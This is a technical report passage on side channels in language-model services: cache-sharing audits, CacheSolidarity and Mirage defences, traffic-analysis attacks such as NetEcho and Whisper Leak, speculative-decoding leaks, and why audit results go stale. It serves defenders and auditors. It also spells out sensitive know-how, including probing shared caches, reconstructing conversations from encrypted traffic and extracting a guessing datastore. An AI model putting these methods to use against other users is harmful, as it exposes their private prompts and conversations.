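If a service reports cached tokens, testers can use a shorter procedure from Sun and colleagues. The procedure involves a long random text, P, and an unrelated one, Q.

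| Request | Cached tokens if the accounts share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Account A sends P | 0 | 0 |
| Account B sends P | Many | 0 |
| Account A repeats P | Many | Many |
| Account B sends Q | 0 | 0 |

The third request checks whether the service cached P. If it reports zero cached tokens, the test is inconclusive, and the tester shouldn't report it as a pass. The fourth request detects a service that reports cached tokens for every prompt.

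In the summer of 2026, Sun and colleagues set out to run this check on 28 of the most heavily used closed models on OpenRouter. They found sharing between accounts for 12 models and no sharing for one on the route they tested. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and four were not tested. They also set up five open-source gateways so that two customers shared one provider key, and all five leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider's promise to separate organisations therefore doesn't protect people who reach it through an intermediary, and testers need to check each such route.

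The check depends on the provider's count, so it can't detect a cache that the provider doesn't report. The count can also differ from what the hardware did. OpenAI warns that the minimum lifetime governs eligibility for the discount and does not guarantee a faster response. A careful tester would use both counts and timings.

### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache, so that other customers' prompts don't affect the timings or the counts. Gu and colleagues recommend this and expect it to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning.

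How much separate caches reduce performance depends on the service. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30% of requests reused text from another user, and everyone who uses the same coding agent sends the same long instructions. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured the effect on public prompts. With separate caches, the median time to first token rose by 44% to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a server with a shared cache could handle about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

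A provider can avoid much of this cost by sharing the public instructions and separating only what follows them. In a replay of 5,713 agent requests, Sun and colleagues estimated that this approach would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5% compared with full sharing. Somebody has to decide correctly which text is public, because attackers can still probe everything before the split.

Intermediaries have more difficulty separating their customers' caches, because Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organisation and OpenAI separates caches only between organisations. App developers can give each customer a different value of `prompt_cache_key`, which OpenAI says helps prevent customers from probing one another. Sun and colleagues tested a similar field at an unnamed provider. Two customers shared a cache in all five trials when they used the same value, and in none of five when the values differed.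 However, the provider did not document the field as a security boundary, so developers who rely on such a field should keep testing it.

### Selective isolation

CacheSolidarity lets customers share cached prompts until their behaviour looks risky. It stores prompts in pieces and records which customer created each piece. When a second customer reuses someone else's text, the system flags the last piece their prompts have in common. From then on, other customers can reuse the text up to that point but not beyond it, unless the next piece is their own.

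If several customers fill in the same form letter with different names, the second customer's request causes the system to flag the end of the shared wording. A third customer who then tries one name after another gets a cache hit on the wording but never on a name.

In tests by Pennas and colleagues, this kept cache reuse and response times within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. Compared with separate caches, it increased reuse by up to 70% and reduced response times by up to 30%. The checks took 0.007 milliseconds per request.

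The system doesn't protect a secret in the first piece of a prompt, or one that the attacker guesses at the first attempt. Pennas and colleagues estimate that an attacker would succeed at the first attempt for 1.5% to 5% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Those figures assume that the attacker has to guess, but someone who already has the text can send it once and get a hit, because the system applies the flag only after the first reuse. Both audits described above use fresh text in every trial, so they would still correctly detect sharing on a service with this defence.

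To save computing, CacheSolidarity can switch itself off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. An administrator sets the threshold. In one test, attacks stopped succeeding only when the threshold reached about 60%, but Pennas and colleagues suggest 20% to 40% for services that need fast responses. Switching off also relies on the assumption that attackers use timing. If the service reports cached tokens, attackers can detect hits even when the server is busy, so the isolation should stay on. The researchers recommend separate caches for absolute security.

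### Delaying hits to look like misses

Mirage keeps the cache shared and hides cache hits by delaying responses. It counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive beginning. By default, the first continuation gets a normal response, but a second one soon afterwards makes Mirage hold back the response until about 97% of responses to cache misses would have started. It delays every later token by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't change.

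Yan and Zhang tested whether classifiers could distinguish cache hits from misses using the time to first token and the gaps between 16 tokens. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hit above a random miss, which is 0.5 for guessing. Mirage, which delays responses, reduced the AUC from 0.99 to 0.56 on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.98 to 0.60 on the 14-billion-parameter model. Shorter delays, chosen to match typical misses, saved time but left an AUC of 0.67 in a related test.

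On public prompts, Mirage kept the median wait within 1.5% of an undefended server's, a difference ordinary users would hardly notice. A customer who triggered the defence waited 418 milliseconds instead of about 150. However, when all users shared a single allowance, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests to a popular sensitive text. Giving each user a separate allowance fixed this, but only in a simulation.

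The protection rests on several assumptions:

- The service has to recognise which beginnings are sensitive and count related guesses together.
- The attacker must not see cached-token counts or discounts, because Mirage changes only the timing. A provider that passes on the savings from caching would have to hide them too.
- Cached text has to disappear before a patient attacker can spread out their guesses. In an idealised test where it never did, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang consider that unrealistic, but it is less so where a service sells 12-hour caching.

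As with CacheSolidarity, someone who already has the full text can learn from a single probe whether it is in the cache. Mirage can prevent this by delaying the first response as well, but then every hit on a sensitive text is slow. Its mathematical guarantee depends on how much hits and misses still differ after the delay, which the researchers estimated with their own classifiers. A better classifier could find a larger difference, so the guarantee is weaker than the word "provable" in the paper's title suggests.

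### What a negative result leaves open

A test can miss sharing if its probes never reach the cached copy. OpenAI keeps cached text on individual machines and chooses a machine partly by load. Suppose a service picks one of ten servers at random for each request. If the victim sends a prompt once, the attacker's probe has a 10% chance of reaching the server that holds it. The chance rises to 41% if the victim sends the prompt five times, and to 93% if they send it 25 times. With 100 servers, sending it 25 times gives only a 22% chance. The timing test needs a lead of 27 percentage points, so with 100 servers it would probably miss the sharing even if every cache hit were instant.

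More samples help, but the number needed grows quickly as cache hits become rarer. If only 5% of probes hit the cache, the test needs about 7,400 timings of each kind to reach the same threshold, even when every hit is faster than every miss. Token counts, where available, can reveal such a leak much sooner.

The cached text also has to be long enough for the test to detect caching. In the 2024 audit, the test worked about equally well for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more, but its accuracy fell to chance as prompts got shorter. A service may cache short prompts without a measurable difference in timing, particularly if it runs a small model on fast hardware.

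Heavy load can also hide the timing difference between cache hits and misses. Pennas and colleagues found that the two became nearly indistinguishable as requests arrived faster, because queueing made up most of the wait. An attacker can wait for a quieter hour, so testers should run the audit at several times of day, including the quietest.

An audit copied exactly from 2024 could also miss cache sharing on newer OpenAI models for a reason unrelated to isolation. By default, GPT-5.6 and later models store a prompt up to the end of its latest message. If a probe matches the first 95% of that message and then differs, it gets no cache hit, even from the same account. Testers can either use identical prompts or mark a cache breakpoint after the shared text in both requests. The same-account test would expose this problem, so it is worth repeating in every audit.

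Finally, some services use a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Since a hit skips the model, the timing difference is much larger. In Yan and Zhang's tests, the difference ranged from about 70 to 450 milliseconds, and an attacker could tell 99.2% of the time whether someone had asked about a given medical topic. Random letters are a poor test of such a cache, so testers should have one account ask an ordinary question about an invented subject and another ask the same question in different words.

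## Why results expire: attackers gain data and better methods

A test result can go out of date even if the provider changes nothing, because it measures how well one attacker does with a fixed amount of training data. Later attackers may have more traces or a better classifier. Saved classifiers also get worse at recognising new traffic, which can make a service look safer than it is. A tester has to separate these effects before comparing this year's score with last year's.

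### What more data did for Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested how data volume affects attacks on one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, using 121,111 conversations. They reused their 100 phrasings of the money-laundering question and added many more Quora questions, giving 9.4 background traces for each target trace. They trained each kind of classifier on increasing amounts of this data and plotted the mean AUPRC over five trials. Every classifier improved with more data, and the BERT-based one, which starts from a small pre-trained language model, improved the most.

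These scores are not comparable with the 90.1% that the best attacker reached on the same service in the main study. If the test set kept the 9.4-to-1 ratio, guessing would score about 10%, compared with about 46% in the main study.

The ratio implies about 109,500 background traces and 11,600 target traces. The main study had 11,716 and 10,000, so nearly all the additional data was background traffic. Such traffic mainly helps an attacker avoid false alarms, as Shadbeh and colleagues found in their Tor study when they kept the target traces fixed and increased the background traces used for training from 2,000 to 20,000. At a cut-off that caught 90% of target visits, the false-positive rate fell from about 0.8% to 0.2%. With 100 background visits for every target visit, precision rose from 53% to 80%. At 10,000 to 1, it would rise only from about 1% to 4%, but the attacker would have a quarter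 as many false alarms to check.

Collecting this much data is not hard. At the pace of the main study, ten machines could do it in about four days.

Each of McDonald and Bar Or's scores is safer to treat as the result for a stated amount of training data than as a "lower bound" on what attackers can do. They use that term partly because the scores were still rising, but it is too strong because they also expect network noise and more varied traffic to weaken the attack.

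### Why a small test can pick the wrong attacker

Some classifiers learn quickly from a few examples and then level off, often because their designers chose a fixed set of features that leaves out some information in the trace. Others need many examples to find the useful patterns but continue to improve. The best classifier in a small test may therefore not be the best for an attacker with ten times the data.

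*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) compared six attacks that identify which of 95 websites a Tor user is visiting. Two reached 90% accuracy with 50 recorded visits per site, three needed 250 and one needed 750. With the full dataset, all six scored between 92% and 98%. A tester who recorded only 50 visits per site would have badly underestimated the other four. The type of classifier was a poor guide to how much data an attack needed, because the two that needed the least were a deep neural network and a much simpler method.

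In Whisper Leak's main study, the BERT-based attacker scored 90.1% on GPT-4o against 87.9% for LightGBM, the decision-tree classifier, and more data widened that lead. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, LightGBM led by 83.5% to 81.0%. McDonald and Bar Or did not repeat the large collection on that model, but the BERT-based attacker could overtake LightGBM if it gained as much there as on GPT-4o. A team that had dropped the BERT-based attacker after the small test would not find out whether it did. The ranking is even less certain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where LightGBM also led, because the researchers had only about two-thirds of the usual data.

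Testers should therefore train their best two or three attackers on all the available traces before choosing one, and compare how fast each attacker's score rises with more data. If the leader has levelled off and the runner-up still gains two points each time the data doubles, the runner-up may be a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

### How NetEcho reconstructs conversations

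Better methods can also let an attacker learn more from the same traffic. Earlier attacks recovered a topic or some of an answer's text. With NetEcho, published in October 2025, Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to reconstruct both the prompt and the answer.

The researchers first sorted existing services into seven deployment scenarios, according to the software that runs the model, the interface and the defences. Only one scenario, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, had full protection. They attacked one service from each of the other six, including two they built to simulate protected deployments.

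To build a library of examples, the attacker asks thousands of similar questions in the same app the victim uses and stores each conversation with its trace. After capturing a victim's trace, the attacker searches the library for conversations with similar traces. A language model then writes an answer that resembles those examples and fits the message lengths in the victim's trace. A second model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the app, keeps those whose traffic best matches the victim's, and adds them to the library for another round. The experiments used three rounds.

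In the same study, a new method worked where an old one had failed. The 2024 token-length attack by Weiss and colleagues relied on OpenAI's API putting exactly two tokens in each packet. By 2025, about 2% of packets no longer fitted that pattern, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that this made the attack ineffective. Their topic classifier did not need exact pairs and still identified most topics. A tester who ran only the 2024 attack would have concluded that the API was now safe.

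### What "70% of the information" means

Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that NetEcho recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation. The figure averages three scores that compare the real and reconstructed text on matching characters, matching words and closeness in meaning, so it does not mean that 70% of the facts were correct.

The researchers give the same three scores for the other conversations that their software retrieved from the library as examples. These scores show how similar the text was before reconstruction began, which helps in judging the reconstruction's score. The table averages the three scores, and the final column also averages over the six services.

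| Text | Retrieved examples | NetEcho's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

Average similarity across the four rows rose from 60% to 71%. Most of the reported recovery was therefore already present in the retrieved examples. The medical prompts came from a database of synthetic patients, and each asked which disease on a list best fitted the symptoms, so two prompts about different patients would share much of their wording.

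Retrieval uses the victim's traffic, so it is part of the attack, and finding a similar conversation can be a serious leak. But the researchers' baselines do not include a prompt picked at random from the same dataset, so nobody can tell how much of the 80% comes from the traffic and how much from the shared template.

The reconstruction improved on the retrieved examples most for legal answers, though the gain depended on the service. On a chatbot that sent tokens one at a time, character similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.86. On the GPT-4o API, which usually sent two tokens together, the reconstructed legal answers were hardly better than the examples. Character similarity reached only 0.49 and closeness in meaning fell from 0.84 to 0.81, although the topic could still be identified from the traffic.

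The researchers also report an average success rate of 95%, counting a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original. The retrieved examples averaged 69% similarity for medical conversations and 52% for legal ones, so the average example would have met this threshold without any reconstruction.

The attack also had favourable conditions. The attacker's examples and the victims' conversations came from the same two datasets, the synthetic patients and a set of clauses from contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The attacker knew which app and model the victim was using, had access to both, and ran a local model that split text into tokens in a similar way. Zhang, Wu and colleagues later expanded the legal test to 100 topics and 80,000 examples for $1,000. Clauses unlike any of the attacker's examples were harder to reconstruct, with an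 average similarity close to 50%. Even these were all contract clauses, whereas a general chatbot's traffic covers a mixture of subjects.

The conditions are easier to meet for a specialised app. For example, a victim's colleague could have an account on the same contract-review tool and know what its users ask. The first set of examples cost about $40 to collect, and reconstructing 1,200 conversations took another $15 in model fees and about 150 hours of GPU time. The provider of such a tool should take NetEcho seriously, especially if the tool streams one token at a time. A general-purpose chatbot would need to be tested separately.

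### A Tor defence that failed after two years

Research on Tor gives a longer record of how defences fare as attacks improve. Tor sends data in units of equal size, so attackers rely mostly on the number, order and timing of packets. In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015), Juarez, Imani and colleagues proposed WTF-PAD, a padding system that fills unusually long gaps in the traffic with dummy packets. It does not delay real data, and in their tests it increased bandwidth use by less than 60%.

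They tested it on 100 home pages, with 40 visits to each. The leading attack was k-NN, which compares a trace with its nearest neighbours among known traces. According to their abstract, its accuracy fell from 91% to 20%, though the detailed results give 17.25%. Three other attacks scored between 15% and 26%. Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so their conclusion that the defence reduced the classifier "to random guessing" was too strong for this test, but the protection looked substantial. Tor's developers were interested in deploying such padding.

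About two years later, Sirinam and Juarez tested WTF-PAD, a defence Juarez had worked on, with 1,000 visits to each of 95 sites. They trained six attacks on the protected traffic, including a new deep neural network, Deep Fingerprinting (DF). The table gives each attack's accuracy without a defence, with WTF-PAD and with Tamaraw, which sends packets at fixed rates.

| Attack | Type | No defence | WTF-PAD | Tamaraw |
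|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | Nearest neighbours | 95.0% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| SDAE | Neural network | 92.3% | 36.9% | 11.8% |
| CUMUL | Running totals of packet sizes | 97.3% | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| AWF | Neural network | 94.9% | 60.8% | 12.9% |
| k-FP | Decision trees | 95.5% | 69.0% | 11.0% |
| DF | Deep neural network | 98.3% | 90.7% | 11.8% |

The result for k-NN was almost the same as in 2015. The original measurement was accurate for that attacker, and a team that repeated the test with k-NN every year would have kept reporting that WTF-PAD worked.

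Better methods only partly explain the change. k-FP, which uses decision trees rather than a deep neural network, reached 69%. Hayes and Danezis, who designed it, had earlier measured 30% against their own version of the padding. Sirinam and Juarez think their larger number of visits explains some of the difference. In *p-FP* (2017), another study of neural networks, the attack on WTF-PAD also did much better with 550 training examples than with smaller sets.

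The table also shows why testers should not choose their reference attacker based on results from unprotected traffic. The k-NN and k-FP attacks differed by half a point without a defence and by 53 points with WTF-PAD.

WTF-PAD no longer stopped the attack, but it still seems to have made rare visits harder to detect. When the test included 20,000 other sites, DF had 96% precision and 68% recall on protected traffic, compared with 99% and 94% on unprotected traffic. The test had about two visits to other sites for each target visit. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the base-rate formula shows that precision would fall to about one-third with the defence and two-thirds without it. These estimates are rough because they are based on rounded figures.

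### Defences with a limit built into the design

No attack exceeded 17% against Tamaraw. The defence added 328% to the bandwidth and 242% to the delay in these tests, but it removes information that a better classifier would need. *Tik-Tok* (2019) presents an attack that adds packet timing to DF. Its designers did not test it against fixed-rate defences because they assumed timing would not help there.

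Another defence, Walkie-Talkie, makes websites look alike in pairs. An attacker who identifies the right pair still has to guess between its two members, which limits accuracy to about 50%. DF scored 49.7%, and 98.4% when Sirinam and Juarez allowed it two guesses. It had extracted almost all the information the defence revealed, so a better classifier could have gained little.

That limit depends on using the same pairs consistently. In a simpler version where the browser picked a random partner for each visit, DF's accuracy rose to 87.2%.

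For a chat service, this suggests that a test of fixed-size padding should stay valid longer than a test of random padding, at least for message sizes. Testers could then focus repeat tests on timing and the number of messages, which the padding does not hide.

### How fast trained attacks age

An attacker's classifier also gradually stops recognising websites as they change, unless it is retrained. Shadbeh and colleagues measured this by collecting traffic from the same place in the United Kingdom at the start of the study, after two months and after six months. They trained five attacks on the first collection only and kept the same cut-offs throughout. The table gives the F1 score, which here combines recall with precision at 10 background visits per target visit.

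| Attack | Start | After 2 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-FP | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.547 |
| DF | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.956 | 0.827 | 0.653 |
| RF | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 |
| Holmes | 0.966 | 0.740 | 0.622 |

Most of the loss was in recall. Over six months, DF's recall fell from 95% to 58%, while its precision fell from 98.5% to 83.6%. Precision would fall much further for rare targets. RF's performance declined least, and its false-positive rate rose by only about 0.8 percentage points. But with 100 non-target visits for every target visit, that rise would cut its precision from at least 90% to about 45%.

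No published study appears to measure how quickly an attack on language model traffic ages. The Tor figures are not a substitute, because web pages and chat services change for different reasons and on different schedules. Ageing is a recognised problem for traffic classifiers in general. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an open challenge, and *SEROA* (2026) names server changes, different devices and changing user behaviour as causes.

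Randomly splitting traces into training and test data hides any loss of accuracy over time, because both sets then contain traces from every week. The literature review in *SEROA* cites recent evaluations in which random splits greatly overestimated performance on later traffic. To measure how long an attacker's training remains useful, a provider can train on the first weeks of a collection and test on each later week separately.

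Ageing means attackers have to keep collecting data, but this may not take much effort. In another experiment by Shadbeh and colleagues, DF reached 90% recall with only 70 training visits per page, and increasing that to 200 added just four percentage points. Attackers who watch many topics on many services have more work to do, since each may need fresh examples.

Conversations that an attacker has already recorded do not become safer with age. Someone who captures a victim's traffic today can collect labelled examples at the same time, store both and try a better classifier years later. The examples will still match the victim's traffic. If the provider improves its padding in the meantime, the change protects only new conversations.

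### Comparing old and new scores

A security team might train DF in January and run the same saved classifier on new traffic in July. If DF ages as it did in the Tor study, its score will fall from 0.967 to 0.685 even though nobody has added a defence. The team could easily report this mistakenly as a large fall in leakage.

Attacks retrained on newer traffic can still do well. Shadbeh and colleagues trained and tested DF separately on two datasets, and it scored 0.945 on the one from 2018 and 0.973 on a later one they collected themselves. The sites and conditions differed, so these scores don't directly measure change over time, but they give no sign that Tor traffic had become harder to classify.

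A team that keeps its old traces as well as its code can separate the possible causes of a changed score.

| Classifier | Test traffic | What the comparison with last year's score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's saved classifier | New | Ageing of the classifier and changes in the leak, mixed together |
| Last year's method, retrained on new traffic | New | Change in what the service leaks to that method |
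| New method, trained on last year's traces | Last year's | Improvement in the method |
| New method, trained on new traffic | New | All changes together, giving the current result |

The comparison is fair only if the amount of training data and the share of target traces stay the same. In an invented example, last year's AUPRC was 93%. On this year's traces, the saved classifier scores 74%, the retrained one 92%, and the new method 95%. The new method scores 96% on last year's traces. The 74% shows only that the old classifier needs retraining. The leak has barely changed, last year's report understated it by about three points, and the score to publish now is 95%.

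Testers should add new methods to the test suite and keep the old ones. On the 2018 Tor dataset, Shadbeh and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.825 for k-FP (2016), 0.945 for DF (2018) and 0.964 for RF (2023). But when they trained the attacks on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada, DF scored 0.939 and RF only 0.046. RF was one of the worst of the five attacks at handling a different network, even though it was the best at handling six months of change.

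Tor researchers can make such comparisons because they share datasets. Researchers studying language model traffic have shared less data. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that the results of earlier studies can't be compared because the studies used separate datasets and different assumptions about the attacker. The traces and code they released with the September 2026 benchmark let testers run old and new classifiers on the same data, though not on traffic from a commercial service.

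## Why results expire: the model and the serving system change

A provider can invalidate a test result without changing its countermeasures. It might retrain the model, move it to faster chips or update the software that runs it, and customers may never hear about the change. Any of these changes can alter the messages an observer records or the response times another customer measures. Leakage can rise or fall, depending on the change and the attacker.

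### How speculative decoding changes message sizes

In speculative decoding, a faster process guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them in a single run. In a typical version, the service keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and then adds the main model's own next token. A step therefore produces several tokens when the guesses are good, but only one when the first guess is wrong. Wei and colleagues name Google and Cerebras among the companies that use the technique and cite speed-ups of two to five times, which give other providers a strong reason to adopt it.

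Suppose the faster process guesses three tokens at a time, and the answer is "You should see a doctor if the rash spreads quickly". The service sends the tokens from each step in one message. The byte counts include the space before each word.

| Step | Guess | Text sent | Tokens | Bytes of text | Bytes if every token is padded to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You can also | You should | 2 | 10 | 32 |
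| 2 | see a doctor | see a doctor if | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | you have a | the | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | pain gets worse | rash | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | spreads or becomes | spreads quickly | 2 | 16 | 32 |

Stock phrases are easier to guess than specific words, so the sequence 2, 4, 1, 1, 2 depends on what the answer is about. Padding each token hides its length but makes the number of tokens in each message easier to work out, because every message is then an exact multiple of 16 bytes.

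The pattern shows up in message sizes if the service sends the tokens from one step together. Some services send them in separate messages, as Wei and colleagues describe ChatGPT doing, so the pattern shows up in the timing instead, as bursts of messages with pauses between them. *Speedbumps* (2026), a study of attacks that slow speculative decoding down, also describes this accept-or-reject behaviour as a possible side channel.

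An attacker can exploit the pattern only if it stays similar when a question is repeated and differs between questions. Wei and colleagues checked this by recording each of 50 medical questions twice on one system. Patterns from the same question had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to 1, and patterns from different questions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8. Even without padding, message size had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of tokens.

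### Identifying a question from 50

Wei and colleagues tested four methods of speculative decoding, which differ mainly in where the guessed tokens come from. Without padding, their classifier identified the question far more often than the 2% expected by chance.

| Method | Source of the guesses | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Text retrieved from a datastore | 100% | 99.6% |
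| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Each method ran with a different main model, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the method. It does suggest that a provider could change the leak by tens of percentage points by replacing one method with another.

The attack could distinguish questions of the same form, with accuracy still above 90% on the three methods tested with questions that all began "What are the symptoms of". But it depended on having seen the questions before, as the classifier had trained on up to 30 recordings of each of the same 50 questions. That is realistic for a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of questions, but users of an open chat write their own. When ChatGPT rephrased the test questions, accuracy fell to 18.8% on LADE,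 20% on BiLD and 40% on REST.

In a harder test, the attacker trained the classifier on symptom questions about a separate list of 50 common diseases. It named a disease with symptoms similar to the real one's 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks from the list. These figures are rough because a language model judged which diseases had similar symptoms.

Temperature had a large effect on three of the four methods, because a higher setting makes the wording of the model's answers vary more. McDonald and Bar Or found no significant effect of temperature on their topic attack, probably because their classifier already had to handle varied answers. A change to a provider's default temperature could therefore invalidate a test of one attack while leaving a test of the topic attack roughly correct.

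The EAGLE test is the closest to a real deployment. The server ran vLLM, the open-source serving program, in a cloud data centre more than 1,500 miles from the client. An attack based on message sizes was right 77.6% of the time, and one based on the time gaps between messages was right 14.4%. The timing attack's accuracy fell to 6.4% on a simulated busy server. The size attack's accuracy did not change, but this is limited evidence that it would stay the same on a real busy server, because the simulation changed only how long each step took.

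### When padding stops working

A provider that pads every token to the same length might pass a test for the token-length attack. If it later turned on speculative decoding, the number of tokens per message would start to leak. Wei and colleagues write that their attack on speculative decoding still exceeds 50% accuracy when token lengths are hidden.

That does not hold for every method or setting. The attack on LADE fell short of that level even at a low temperature, and at a temperature of 1.0 accuracy was about 30% on BiLD and 20% on LADE. Even 20% is ten times the accuracy of guessing, so the old test result would no longer describe the service.

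Padding whole messages to a fixed size is more robust, but the right size depends on how many tokens the service sends at once. A 32-byte block holds about seven average English tokens. If a new drafting method sometimes delivers ten at once, those messages need a second block, and an observer can again tell which steps had many guessed tokens accepted. Engineers who change the number of tokens guessed per step should check the size of the largest message the service can now produce.

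Wei and colleagues suggest sending the tokens from one step separately, evenly spaced over the time the step takes, but they did not test this. It would avoid the need for large blocks. They point out that the service would also have to limit how many messages it sends per step and hold back the surplus, which could slow the answer.

### Leaks from the guessing data

REST creates another risk that network tests and cache audits don't cover. It guesses the next tokens by searching a datastore for text that matches the answer so far, and a provider might fill that datastore with private documents or past conversations. When several tokens arrive in one step, the datastore must contain that sequence. A customer who can see how many tokens each step produced can therefore extract the datastore's contents piece by piece.

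Wei and colleagues extracted text from a datastore of 120,000 public conversations. They recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours by repeatedly asking the model to continue phrases they had already extracted. Asking for random paragraphs yielded only about 70,000. Padding does not prevent this extraction, because attackers can decrypt their own answers. The researchers recommend using only public data for guessing, and removing names and other personal details.

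### Multi-token prediction and diffusion models

Some models use multi-token prediction, in which they predict several upcoming tokens at once. The service can check these predictions as it would check a draft from a smaller model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek had started using this technique and suggested that it may create a similar leak.

Their measurements fit that suspicion, since the number of tokens that arrived together varied with the text on DeepSeek's services but hardly at all on the GPT-4o API. But other parts of DeepSeek's system could have caused the uneven grouping. Recording the same prompts with multi-token prediction on and off would test this directly, and DeepSeek or anyone who hosts one of its open models could do it.

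Diffusion language models are a bigger change. They start with rough or blank text and refine many tokens together, instead of writing from left to right. A service built on one might send whole blocks of text, which would hide the lengths of individual tokens. If the number of refinement rounds depended on the text, the timing of the blocks could still leak information about it. There appears to be no published traffic-analysis study of these models, so a provider that adopts one should run a new baseline test rather than rely on earlier results.

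### Larger models and faster chips

A cache hit saves the work of processing the start of a prompt, and the more work it saves, the easier it is for another customer to tell a hit from a miss. Pennas and colleagues measured this on models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For the smallest, hits and misses took about the same time. For the others, a gap appeared once the shared text reached a certain length, then grew as the text got longer. The gap was larger for larger models and appeared at shorter lengths.

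Faster chips, by contrast, narrowed the timing gap between cached and uncached prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model processed uncached prompts much faster on an Nvidia H100 than on the older A100, so a cache hit saved less time. The 70-billion-parameter model still had a visible gap on two H100s, so a provider that upgrades its chips and its model together can't assume that the two effects will cancel out.

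Changing the model's size or upgrading the chips affects how easily a timing test can detect that customers share a cache, but not whether they share one. An audit that found no leak on a small, fast model is therefore weak evidence about a larger model with the same cache settings. If an audit stops finding a leak after a chip upgrade, customers may still be sharing a cache, but the timing test can no longer detect it. Where the service reports the number of cached tokens, auditors can use those counts to detect sharing without relying on timing.

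Faster chips shorten the gaps between the messages a network observer sees. They can also change the size of the messages if the server sends whatever text is ready at fixed intervals. At 20 milliseconds per token, a server that sends every 200 milliseconds puts ten tokens in each message. On hardware twice as fast, it would put in 20, which hides more. When the server is busy and tokens take 40 milliseconds, each message holds only five and the observer gets a more detailed trace, so the same service could leak different amounts at different times of day.

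### Retrained models

Providers often update a model by training it further on new examples, without changing its architecture. The 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues includes both Qwen3-14B-Base and a version of it with extra training in scientific reasoning. Their classifier recognised 100% of the traces from the base model and 96.7% of those from the version with extra training. The models it most often confused with each other had different architectures.

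Further training changes the traffic because it changes what the model writes. Longer answers, more lists or different stock phrases alter the sizes and number of messages. A classifier trained on traffic from the old version may do worse on the new one, as attacks on Tor did when their training data aged. An attacker who can tell the versions apart knows when to collect new training examples.

This pair is an extreme case, since a base model has had none of the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and a small monthly update might have a much smaller effect. The benchmark doesn't show whether further training makes topics easier or harder to identify. Accuracy on prompt categories varied widely across the ten models, so replacing one model with another could plausibly raise or lower a provider's score by ten points or more.

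An update to the serving software could change a service's fingerprint even if the model stays the same. One of the most informative features in the benchmark was the size of the smallest burst of data in a response. It barely varied between responses from one model, and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think it may reflect how the serving software ends a stream or attaches extra information to it.

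### Adding tools to a chatbot

Giving a chatbot tools changes its traffic more than retraining does. A text answer is a fairly even stream of small messages. An agent that creates an image sends a description, pauses, then transfers a large file. One that draws a diagram through an outside service sends some text, makes a single request, then sends nothing for a long time. The observer can then also see file sizes, pauses and connections to other companies, so leakage generally rises.

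Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested their attack, AgentPrint, on 50 popular custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular jobs. It identified the right agent 86.7% of the time using all the traffic around a session. Agents that used unusual outside services were the easiest to recognise, and those that mostly wrote text were the hardest.

The researchers assume the provider already groups tokens and pads messages, for example to a multiple of 32 bytes. These defences hide small differences in text length but do little to hide a ten-second pause or a two-megabyte image. A provider that tested its padding on text chats and then added tools would need to test again, even if the padding still worked as designed.

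Knowing which agents someone uses can reveal more than the subject of one conversation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tried to infer users' occupations, grouped into 12 categories, from the agents they used over time. They counted an attempt as successful if the right category was among the attacker's top three guesses. This would happen 25% of the time by chance if every category were equally likely.

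| Users | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful | 73.9% |
| 5,538 simulated users across all occupations | 58.9% |
| 49 real users | 69.1% |

The figure for real users is indirect because the researchers based it on which agents participants said they preferred, not on recordings of their traffic. An attacker would first have to identify the agents, and in the simulations, accuracy at inferring occupations fell almost in line with accuracy at identifying agents. The figure still suggests that a provider adding a store of specialised agents should consider what a user's whole history reveals.

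### Changing how agents work together

In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, teams of two to five agents worked on tasks such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. The observer could see the traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents. A classifier identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy according to the abstract, but the detailed results list 85.3% and 86.0% for two ways of organising the team.

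Switching between two arrangements of the agents cut the classifier's accuracy from 83% to 52%. In one arrangement, every agent could talk to every other, while in the other, a central planner handed out the work and combined the results.

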